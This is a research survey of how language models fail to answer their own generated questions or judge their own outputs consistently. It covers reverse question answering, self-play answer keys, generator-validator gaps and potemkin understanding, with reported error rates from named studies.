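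*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls an output an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data. It treats factual error separately. In one example, a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the Olympics took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. This answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it is inconsistent with the document.

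By this definition, answering "Vera Holt" when asked who ran the mill before 1911 is an intrinsic hallucination, no matter who wrote the question. An error is a generation-answering inconsistency only if the model wrote the question. The term also covers errors that are hard to call hallucinations, such as replying that the text doesn't say who ran the mill.

A model is inconsistent under rewording when it gives different results on different wordings of the same question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and their paraphrases. For some models, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all versions on more than a fifth of questions (at most about 23%). The study used deterministic decoding, which has no random sampling, so the wording probably caused the differences.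 In a round trip, the wording stays the same and the task changes from writing to answering. If the model samples its output at random, a1 and a2 may differ for that reason alone, so the evaluator should collect several fresh answers or turn sampling off.

A model may also answer differently in short and long replies, as ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš found in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025). They asked 16 models for facts both one at a time and five at a time, without a source text. They call two answers aligned if both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. By that standard, 57 of the 80 pairs in the invented example are aligned, although the two answers might differ in up to nine of them.

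Their results suggest one way a1 could be worse than a2. When a model gave five facts in one reply, accuracy fell from 51% for the first to 30% for the fifth. A model that writes a whole quiz with answers in one reply might lose accuracy in the same way, although having the source text in the prompt could help.

A generator-validator gap is different again, because the model judges an answer instead of producing a second one.

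### Borderline answers

All these measures require each answer to be either right or wrong, but some answers are hard to classify. "Who owned the mill in 1911?" has two defensible answers because the mill changed hands that year. If a1 is "Vera Holt" and a2 is "her brother", the answers differ but neither is wrong. The proof that disagreement implies an error assumes a single right answer, so it fails here. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) handles this with separate grading instructions for questions with one answer, questions with several, and ambiguous questions.

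Answers can also differ in wording or detail without conflicting. If the question is when the brother started running the mill, "1902" and "nine years before the sale" are the same answer. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two answers from Gemini 3.1 gave the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. By contrast, two answers from Claude 4.7 about secure web connections (HTTPS) conflicted. One listed encryption and domain validation as guarantees, while the other described encryption as the only guarantee. Both got quality scores of 9 or above, so a grader who marks answers one at a time can miss a contradiction.

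The evaluator needs to decide in advance how to score partly right answers. If the question is "To whom did the brother sell the mill, and why?", the answer "to pay a debt" covers only the second part. A strict evaluator would count it as wrong and a lenient one as right. Reporting both error rates would show how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

The choice matters most for copied sentences, such as the excerpts that LLMinds' system supplied as reference answers. A lenient evaluator would fail only one of the four that Sajdoková and colleagues print, while an evaluator who accepted only the answer itself could fail all four. Copying can also hide a misunderstanding. A reader who wrongly thinks Vera Holt ran the mill could copy the same sentence about the sale as a reader who knows her brother did. It would be better to count copied excerpts separately and to ask for an answer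 of a few words when collecting a2, so that the model has to choose between "her brother" and "Vera Holt".

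## How often models get their own questions wrong

There seems to be no published study in which a current leading model writes questions and answers from a source text, then answers the questions afresh, with people marking both sets of answers. No published test of this kind covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026, even without a source text. The available figures come from older or smaller models, or from related tasks. When people have checked the reference answers in a machine-written set, they have usually found between a fifth and two fifths of them wrong. That range probably overstates how often a model can't answer its own question, because some of the wrong answers belong to bad questions, and one of the studies deliberately selected questions that were hard for the model.

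### Rewriting a question so that no option is right

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten of the newest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took questions from five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and office work. The model first named the concept behind each question, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction, which produced 491 concepts. They then applied twelve tests in which the model had to solve or judge its own earlier output. There were 3,951 instances, each of them one test on one question with one model. The models had no source text.

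Only two of the twelve tests make the model answer its own question. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the correct answer. The example in the prompt changes "What is 3 + 5?", with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, to "What is 3 + 15?". The model passes if it then picks "None of the above" when answering its rewritten question.

In the other test, the options stay the same. The model has to change the question so that the option just before the original right answer becomes correct. If London is listed just before Paris in a question about the capital of France, the model can ask for the capital of England instead.

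Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded questions that the model had got wrong in their original form, so every model had shown it could answer a question before changing it. They also excluded questions for which "None of the above" made no sense, about a quarter of those that reached this stage. One asked which of three books was leftmost on a shelf and listed all three as options.

The table shows the scores for four of the models, corrected for chance so that random guessing scores 0. The percentages, calculated from these scores, are how often each model picked the answer it was supposed to make correct.

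| Model | "None of the above", chance-corrected | As a percentage | Previous option, chance-corrected | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 77% | 0.26 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 45% | 0.47 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.42 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 30% | 0.47 | 60% |

These scores look very poor, but they are very imprecise. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.21, which implies that each score is based on only about 9 to 18 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far ahead on one test and last on the other, so the table doesn't show which model is best at answering its own questions.

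GPT-5.2 answered the original questions correctly, so it would still be surprising if it did barely better than guessing on versions it had just altered slightly. One possible explanation is faulty rewriting. Suppose a model changes "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 6?" and overlooks that 9 is one of the options. If it then answers 9, it fails the test because of a bad question, even though its answer is right. Nobody checked the rewritten questions for this, because Mancoridis and Hitzig designed their measure to work without an answer key. They did audit 200 outputs from across the tests to see whether the models had followed instructions. GPT-5-Pro flagged 37 of them, but Mancoridis and Hitzig read ten of those and found nothing wrong with any. GPT-5-Pro was told to ignore whether the content was correct, so it would have passed "What is 3 + 6?".

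Another possibility is that models tend to avoid "None of the above". Three of the four models did better on the test without this option, but with samples this small that could easily be chance. Random variation in the models' output probably explains less. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 instances five times each, an average of 92% of runs agreed with their instance's most common result.

The medical part of the study gives somewhat steadier averages because it pools the models. The mean chance-corrected score was 0.47 for "None of the above" and 0.61 for the previous option, or about 58% and 71% before the correction. When a model wrote an example of a medical concept and then judged whether it was valid, the mean was 0.94. The models were therefore much less consistent at solving questions than at judging examples they had written, though a tendency to say yes would also raise the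 score for judging examples.

### The link between consistency and medical mistakes

For the medical part, Mancoridis and Hitzig used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in simulated conversations with patients. In one, a patient mentioned fainting at work and high blood sugar. The reply included too few questions about the fainting and no clear instructions for measuring blood sugar at home. For each mistake, the dataset records whether a given model repeats it in a similar conversation.

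Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted these mistakes under 49 medical concepts and fitted a regression to 440 model-concept pairs to measure how strongly the mistakes were linked to self-consistency. A rise of 0.1 in self-consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (log-odds coefficient 1.116). The link is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.036), after adjusting for correlation among results from the same model.

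The link is weak evidence about models answering their own questions, because ten of the twelve tests averaged into the consistency score involve judging rather than answering. Mancoridis and Hitzig recalculated the result leaving out one test at a time, and only one omission substantially weakened the link. In that test, which is not in the table, the model gives a right answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then has to say whether the explanation is incomplete. Within a single model, the coefficient was only 0.147, which is not distinguishable from zero.

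### Writing a question for a given answer

Balepur and colleagues tested reverse question answering on 16 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the early Claude models. Without a source text, each model wrote a question for a given answer and then answered that question from scratch.

The test used 3,443 answers, each of which already had a suitable question:

- 900 whole numbers between 100 and 999, with one-step sums such as "What is 26 times 4?"
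- 743 numbers with some accompanying text, such as the year in which a particular pope died
- 900 well-known names and facts from quizzes for middle-school students
- 900 obscure ones from college quizzes

Each answer came with a question, so Balepur and colleagues could compare how well a model answered that question with how well it wrote its own question for the same answer. When the answers were numbers, the models were far worse at writing questions than at answering them. For whole numbers, the difference in accuracy was over 0.80 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for Llama 3 and Command-R. For answers that were names or facts, the models were slightly more accurate at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons.

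The size of the gap on numbers is partly due to how easy the sums are. Getting 26 times 4 right takes little skill, but a model asked to write a question whose answer is 488 can choose any question, including one too hard for it to answer. With names, this freedom helps. A model given "Vincent van Gogh" can ask about the painting it knows best, whereas an existing question may be about any painting the quiz writer chose. This is probably why the result reversed, though Balepur and colleagues suggest instead that training data contain many requests to describe a named thing and few to invent a sum with a given result.

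The judging was mostly automatic. GPT-4o checked whether each generated question had the intended answer, and its verdicts matched human judgments 90% of the time. The automatic checks of the models' answers matched human judgments 94% of the time on average. Balepur's team also had students mark 1,280 questions and 1,280 answers by hand, and found the same pattern.

### Bad questions with right answers

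GPT-4 wrote a question asking for the sum of the first eight primes, which was supposed to have the answer 488. When GPT-4 later had to answer the question, it correctly gave 77, so the fault was in the question. Someone who saw only the question with 488 as its answer would reasonably but mistakenly conclude that GPT-4 couldn't add up eight primes.

Claude Opus made a similar mistake. For the intended answer "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. When it later answered this question, it used the right figures, 193 members and five with a veto, and correctly gave 188. Balepur and colleagues report that models often answered their own invalid questions correctly, in 33% of cases for Claude Opus. In these cases, the models had enough knowledge to see that the question didn't fit the intended answer, but had not used it while writing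 the question.

In the number tests, models rarely gave a wrong fresh answer to a valid question. When the intended and fresh answers differed, the question was usually bad, and sometimes the model also answered it wrongly. With obscure facts, models usually failed by writing a valid question and then being unable to answer it. This is the closest the test comes to an inconsistency between generating and answering, but it can be explained by the difficulty of recall. A model given the title *The Hunt in the Forest* may well remember that it was Paolo Uccello's last painting. Producing the title from a question about Uccello's last painting is harder, just as people find it harder to recall a name than to recognise it. A model answering from a source text would not have to recall the title, because the text would contain it.

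To find out why models wrote invalid questions for numerical answers, Balepur's team read samples of valid and invalid questions from three of the stronger models. The invalid ones often needed several steps, such as adding up the legs on a human, a cat and a spider. The valid ones usually needed a single calculation or fact, such as the number of days in a leap year for the answer 366. The team suspects that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because people tend to favour complex outputs even when they are wrong. Giving GPT-4 worked examples or telling it to reason step by step made little difference.

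All these models are old, and current ones would probably detect that the first eight primes don't add up to 488. Based on their results, Balepur and colleagues advise teachers to write the questions and have the model answer them if the answers are numbers. If the answers are names, they suggest that the teacher pick the answers and have the model write the questions.

### Machine-written answer keys that people have marked

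*Focusing on Students, not Machines*, a 2024 bachelor's thesis by Philip Breuer and Gérôme Meyer, comes closest to measuring how often reference answers are wrong for questions written from a source text. Their system takes course documents, such as slides and scripts, and a list of learning objectives, then prompts a model to write questions and reference answers. They restricted it to questions that require students to remember, understand or apply something, because such questions have short answers that are practical to grade. In the manual check described earlier, a quarter of Llama-3-8B's reference answers were wrong.

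This comes close to measuring how often a model gets its own questions wrong, because one model wrote and answered the questions with the source text available, and people judged the result. But the one-quarter figure is a share of all the questions, including those that went beyond the documents. The model also did not answer any of the questions a second time, so there is no error rate for fresh answers. Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024.

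An earlier paper, *Self-Instruct* (2022), found the same contrast between good questions and bad answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 invent tasks, with an input where needed, and then write the outputs. The tasks included questions, writing exercises and other instructions, and were not based on a source text. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58%. All parts of the example were right in 54%.

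Those percentages are enough to estimate how often GPT-3 failed at its own valid tasks. Between 54 and 58 of every 100 examples had both a valid task and a correct output, so 34 to 38 of the 92 valid tasks had a bad output, or 37% to 41%. This is the highest rate among the studies here, which is unsurprising because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions at the time. It could imitate the form of a sensible task much more easily than it could carry one out. The pattern in the 2025 exam task was therefore not new, and even a model with very limited abilities can produce it.

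Many studies of machine-written questions cannot give a rate like this because they don't judge the question and the answer separately. Zhang and colleagues rated answers to their Wikipedia questions on a scale that combines accuracy with the amount of detail, so a correct answer that is too brief gets 3 out of 5. They use these ratings to measure the questions, assuming that a good question will get a good answer when the paragraph is available. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a good question gets a low rating if a model answers it badly.

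### Letting the model answer twice before people do

Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2025), in *Generate-Then-Validate*, deliberately made the same assumption to filter questions. They gave Phi-2, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, a learning objective such as describing the impact of human activity on wetlands, but no source text. Phi-2 wrote a question, then four options one at a time, then picked the right one and explained it. The system was meant to produce many questions, for example 200 for each objective, and discard most of the bad ones.

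The filter makes Phi-2 answer its own question again. The program shuffles the options, in case Phi-2 favors a particular position, and adds "None of the above". It then reads the probability that Phi-2 gives to each option's letter. The program keeps the question if one option has a much higher probability than the rest, and discards it if the probabilities are spread out, because the question may be ambiguous or the options badly chosen. Another filter checks that Phi-2 matches the question to the learning objective it came from. Neither filter catches a wrong answer if Phi-2 gives it a high probability again.

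Seven human experts then answered 64 of the surviving questions. This is a better test than asking experts whether a given answer looks right, because a plausible wrong answer can easily persuade a reader who sees it first. Wei and colleagues report that most of the experts agreed that the questions had clear answers. So a very small model can produce usable questions and answers if it writes far more than are needed and a filter removes the doubtful ones. However, the 64 questions had already passed the filters, so they provide little evidence of how often Phi-2 gets its own questions wrong before filtering.

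### Answer keys in self-play training

A wrong answer key does a different kind of damage when a model trains on it. In self-play training, a model sets problems for itself and learns from trying to solve them, which saves developers the expense of collecting problems and answers from people. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-play system for mathematics that separately trains two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems without any source text, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

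No one supplies the reference answers. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. Let p be the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger gets a reward of

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

with a deduction if the problem is too similar to others in the same batch. If all ten answers match, p is 1 and the reward is 0, because the problem is too easy. If five match, the reward is 1, and if seven match, it is 0.6. The Challenger therefore learns to write problems on which the Solver disagrees with itself about half the time.

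In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate problems, and the program keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match. The Solver then trains on these problems and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the reference answer, even if both are wrong.

According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share of correct reference answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, as judged by a stronger model such as GPT-4.

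More of the reference answers were wrong because the problems were getting harder, as the Challenger is rewarded for finding ones that the Solver struggles with. The Solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks still rose from 42.6 to 49.9 with Qwen3-4B-Base as the starting model. The selection also removes problems on which eight or more answers agree, which probably have the most reliable reference answers. The error rates of 21% and 37% on the selected problems therefore don't show how often the model would fail an ordinary question it had written.

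Training can evidently tolerate many more errors than a school quiz can, at least for a while. In a longer run, the same model's average reached 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A version with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause of the decline, but worsening reference answers are an obvious possibility. The problems themselves can also be faulty. When the researchers switched off the filter, the model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, which they attribute partly to ambiguous or badly posed problems that the filter would have removed.

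Other self-play systems avoid relying on the model's own vote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model also writes and solves its own tasks, but these are programming tasks, so running the code can show whether a solution works. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares both systems with SPICE, which retrieves documents from a large collection and bases its problems and answers on them. Of the three, SPICE is the most like writing a quiz from a source text. But a document is a weaker check than a running program, since a person or a model still has to read it correctly.

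### Answer keys written by people

People also write wrong answer keys. The best-known example is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other material on the web, and MMLU is one of the five benchmarks Mancoridis and Hitzig drew their questions from. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts re-check 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

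These errors include unclear questions, questions with no right option or more than one, and keys that mark the wrong option. The share of wrong keys is therefore lower than 6.49%. The students may have introduced some of the errors when they copied the questions, rather than a teacher when writing them.

Even so, 6.49% is well below the 25% of wrong reference answers from Llama-3-8B and the 42% of bad outputs from GPT-3. The comparison is rough because MMLU questions come from exams that were presumably already used, so people had some chance to correct them, whereas the machine-written answers were first drafts. The subjects and formats also differ, and a multiple-choice key leaves less room for error than a written answer. A fair comparison would have people and models write questions with answers about the same source texts, and have the same judges mark all of them without knowing who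 wrote which.

The virology result suggests that the judges would also need to be good, because they couldn't rely on an existing human answer key alone. Mancoridis and Hitzig's study has a small version of this problem, because it would have excluded an MMLU question if the answer key was wrong and the model answered correctly.

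## Related gaps between producing an answer and judging it

A model can also produce a good answer and then misjudge it in tasks unrelated to quizzes. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Researchers have measured failures like this far more thoroughly than wrong answers to questions a model wrote itself, though mostly in models from 2023 to early 2025.

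### Writing well and choosing badly

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models are better at generating text and images than at understanding them, by human standards. Training rewards a model directly for reproducing expert-like output, so its ability to produce such output may not depend on understanding it. They state the hypothesis for a task t as:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

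Here g is a score for generation, u is a score for understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis is that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will understand it considerably better. A model could therefore be better at understanding than at generating and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people who generate equally well understood even better.

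One of their two tests, selective evaluation, compares writing a response with choosing one from a list. In the summer of 2023, they ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets of dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, everyday reasoning and logical inference. Crowdworkers judged the models' responses and the human-written ones that came with the datasets, and also did the multiple-choice task. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing, and on seven of those, both models did.

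GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of an article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was right every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate. West and colleagues made the subtly wrong summaries by replacing up to two names or other details in the article with similar ones from elsewhere in the same article, then having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. For the mill passage, this method could produce a summary in which the brother buys the mill from Vera Holt.

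There were three wrong options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4's score of 19% suggests that something about the wrong summaries led it to choose them. GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and a person had written the right one, so the score may partly reflect a preference for a certain style of prose. In a separate comparison, the crowdworkers also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones, mainly because they were longer, more elegant and more informative.

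When a writing task had strict rules, however, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text followed the rules than at following them. One task was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but leave a model little freedom in writing.

Selective evaluation is only loosely related to question writing, because the model never writes a question. But the strict-rules result suggests that the gap depends on how many outputs would be acceptable. For example, a model has far more acceptable options when it writes a question about the mill than when it has to say who ran it.

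### Questions about a text the model wrote

In the other test, interrogative evaluation, the model answers questions about its own output. West and colleagues had a model write an article to match a one-line summary and then pick the best summary of that article from a list. In two similar tasks, the model wrote the start of a conversation or a scene and then had to pick the right continuation. They used only texts that people had checked and found correct. The models still often made errors, and people who answered the same questions were consistently more accurate.

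Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a model failing its own question, because the model must answer from a text in front of it. Here, though, the model wrote the text and the researchers supplied the question. If a model can misread an article it has just written, it can presumably misread someone else's. But the experiment does not show how often a model would fail questions it chose itself, which might be easier than the researchers'.

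The comparison with people is also incomplete. West and colleagues assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not test this by having people write articles. The assumption seems reasonable for simple questions, but less so for choosing between very similar summaries.

They also questioned GPT-4 by hand about its own stories. In one story, three friends build a house after years of "saving money and sketching designs". When asked how many designs the story has in total, GPT-4 replied that it mentions only one. That is a clear mistake. Some of the other supposed mistakes, which an earlier version, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), also prints, are debatable:

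- GPT-4 said that Bob, the architect, had sketched the house once. The researchers' answer is that he sketched many designs over the years, but the story has all three friends sketching in those years and only one sketch that is definitely Bob's.
- GPT-4 said that the story suggests the plumbing came after the walls and roof. The researchers marked this wrong because plumbers usually work before the walls go up, which is general knowledge and not in the story.

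In both cases, the researchers' reference answer is open to challenge, which shows that people can also write a question about a short text and give a doubtful answer. The researchers looked for simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these examples can't be used to estimate its error rate.

In a test with images, Midjourney drew 100 scenes and other models answered 1,871 questions about the pictures. People were right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the source of the scenes, compared with 85% to 91% for the best version of BLIP-2 and 56% to 74% for Google's Bard. Since one system drew the pictures and another answered the questions, these results can't show that any model failed to understand its own work.

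### Saying whether an answer is right

Li and colleagues studied the generator-validator gap, in which a model gives an answer and then disagrees with it. They use a generator query to get an answer from a model and a validator query to have the same model judge that answer. The obvious measure, how often the model approves its own answers, is flawed because a model that said "Yes" to everything would score 100% whatever the answers were.

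To prevent this, they made the consistent reply unpredictable. In three of their six tasks, the generator query asked for either a good answer (r = 1) or a deliberately bad one (r = −1). The model's judgment of that answer, v, is 1 for good and −1 for bad, and the pair is consistent when v = r. In the other three tasks, the model had to choose between two options in random order. A model that always says "Yes" or always picks option A therefore scores about 50%.

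The table shows the percentage of consistent pairs for three of the models they tested in June 2023.

| Task | What the model writes | What the model judges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or wrong answer to a sum | Whether the answer is right | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | A change to one number so that an equation reaches or misses a target | Whether the new equation is true | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
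| Prompt prioritisation | A text that fits a persona, despite a conflicting request | Which of two personas probably wrote it | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | A right and a misleading answer to a trivia question | Which of the two is right | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | A rewrite in a given style, such as humorous | Whether the original or the rewrite has more of the style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
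| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | | | 75.8 | 79.1 | 59.9 |

Li and colleagues left out the GPT models' results on harmful questions because those models gave the same stock reply to everything.

A model can get a low score even when it judges well. In one printed example, the model was asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It should have stayed in character, but wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. When asked who probably wrote this, it chose an advocate of the Second Amendment. The judgement was sensible and the mistake was in the writing, but the pair counts as inconsistent. Similarly, when GPT-4 added the first eight primes, it failed at writing the question and succeeded at answering it.

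GPT-4 was very consistent on trivia, the task most like answering a quiz. But the model had no source text, and it had to choose between a right answer and a misleading one, both of which it had written in the same reply. Judging a single answer on its own would probably be harder.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a stricter measure that covers more than the answer the model happens to give. A model assigns some probability to many possible answers, and they expect it to be more willing to approve those it is more likely to produce. On the mill question, a model that is more likely to answer "her brother" than "Vera Holt" should also be more confident in saying "Yes" to "her brother". For each question and candidate answer, they compute two scores:

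generator score = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the question

validator score = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no"), when the prompt asks whether the answer is right

They then calculate the correlation between the two scores across all questions and candidates, where 100 means perfect agreement. For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, correctly answered that a poodle is a mammal, but was fairly unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". For olives, its most probable completion was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

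The correlation between Gemma's two scores was 76.4 on questions like these about categories, partly because both scores are usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among the right answers alone, the correlation was 54.8. Among right answers to trivia questions it was only 19.4, so the second score was a poor guide to which of those answers the model was most likely to produce.

This measure can detect a problem that a single answer would not reveal. Two models might both answer "her brother", but one might give "Vera Holt" almost as much probability and judge it correct when asked. However, the low correlations come from models with two or three billion parameters, and none of the tests involved answering questions about a supplied passage.

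### Defining a concept and failing to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study models that can define a concept but can't apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it recognised that they don't.

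Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a person's correct definition normally counts as evidence of understanding. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same mistake. An examiner therefore needs only a few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone set. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set S of examples such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but not everywhere.

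Šindelář and Bojar's exam task relied on similar reasoning and used question writing as a kind of keystone. If models can write good questions about material they misread, their questions are weaker evidence of understanding than a teacher's. The reasoning applies to question writing better than the error rates do, because a model can define a haiku from general knowledge, but a question about the mill has to come from the passage.

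Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they were still wrong on about 28% of questions about whether something was an example of it, and on 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example.

The paper's table lists the first of these rates as 0.55, which is twice the error rate, so that 1 means random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The table does not double the other two rates. The version in the conference proceedings gives the first rate as 0.44, which looks like a mistake, since the rates for the seven models are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

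A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the keystone idea is wrong about people, because students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. The post also criticises the paper for having no human results to compare with and for doubling the rates, which makes them look worse. But it reverses the doubling by halving all three rates, and wrongly concludes that models failed only about 20% of the writing and editing tasks. Its author accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

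Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Because a definition alone might be too weak a test, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding the concept. This stricter test improved performance on ten further examples only modestly. They also considered whether the tasks were so hard that people would fail them too, and printed mistakes that they think no one who understood the concepts would make.

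Hand-picked mistakes can't replace a comparison with humans, particularly since some of the tasks are difficult. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of payoffs for two players in which every number is different and exactly the specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A student who can define Pareto optimality could still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind, but they failed only 18% and 27% of the time, respectively, when writing examples of psychological biases. The 40% average therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

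### Grading answers to self-written questions

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether each item it had written was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average (the paper doubles this and reports 0.22). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. This suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps, though the two models differ in other ways.

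In another of their tests, a model first answers a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers each one. It then writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. Finally, it grades both versions in separate prompts, and should accept the original and reject the altered one. The grades were not as expected about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

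The 31% figure depends on Claude's grading of its own answers, so it doesn't measure how often Claude fails questions it wrote. In the paper's main example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. In other cases, Claude may have answered wrongly and then approved the answer, which the test doesn't detect.

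Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that rejects its own answer must have been wrong either when it answered or when it graded. This reasoning holds if the question has one clear answer, but a question the model wrote itself may not have one. Their grading prompt also required an answer to be completely correct, including the reasoning. The model could therefore reject a right answer because the explanation was slightly careless, and this would count as a failure to understand the concept.

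Grading also requires different abilities from answering. To answer "Who ran the mill before 1911?", a model has to find the brother in the passage. To grade the answer "Vera Holt", it has to notice that a plausible name is wrong, and it may be biased towards accepting answers. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other, so a teacher could not use even an accurate measure of grading errors to work out how many answers in a quiz are wrong.

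### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues closed most of the gap by training a model on its own output, with no correct answers supplied, which suggests that the gap did not come from a lack of understanding. They had Alpaca-30B answer and judge as before, kept only the pairs in which the judgement matched the answer, and trained the model on those. They then repeated the process with the improved model, and after three rounds average consistency had risen from 65% to 94%. The starting point is higher than in the table because the model could reason step by step on the arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, gave no improvement.

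The model also got better at some tasks. Its success rate at staying in character despite a conflicting request rose from 42% to 84%. Li and colleagues think this is because answers the model approves are more likely to be right, which makes the training examples better than average.

On trivia questions, consistency rose from 80% to 96%, but the share of right answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. On plan arithmetic, consistency kept rising from the first round to the third, while the share of equations changed correctly fell from 63% to 48%. Li and colleagues warn that a model can be consistent when both its answer and its judgement are wrong.

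RankAlign, the training method that Rodriguez and colleagues propose, makes the model's judgements follow its answers more directly. It takes two question-answer pairs, one of which has an answer that the model is clearly more likely to produce. It then trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for that pair, w, than for the other pair, l, by minimising the average of:

−log σ(β [log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l)])

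The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the difference matters. The formula contains nothing about which answer is right. If the model is more likely to answer "Vera Holt" than "her brother", training will also push it to approve "Vera Holt" more readily.

According to the abstract, this closes the gap by 31.8% on average. The results section shows that the figure is a rise of 31.8 points in the correlation, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On the questions about categories, for example, Gemma's correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, with little change in accuracy. On trivia, the same method made the model's answers worse, as the table shows.

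| Gemma-2-2B on trivia questions | Correlation among right answers | How highly the model ranks the right answer | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.4 | 52.8 | 63.7% |
| After training on right answers | 18.4 | 59.3 | 99.9% |
| After RankAlign | 56.8 | 9.6 | 39.8% |

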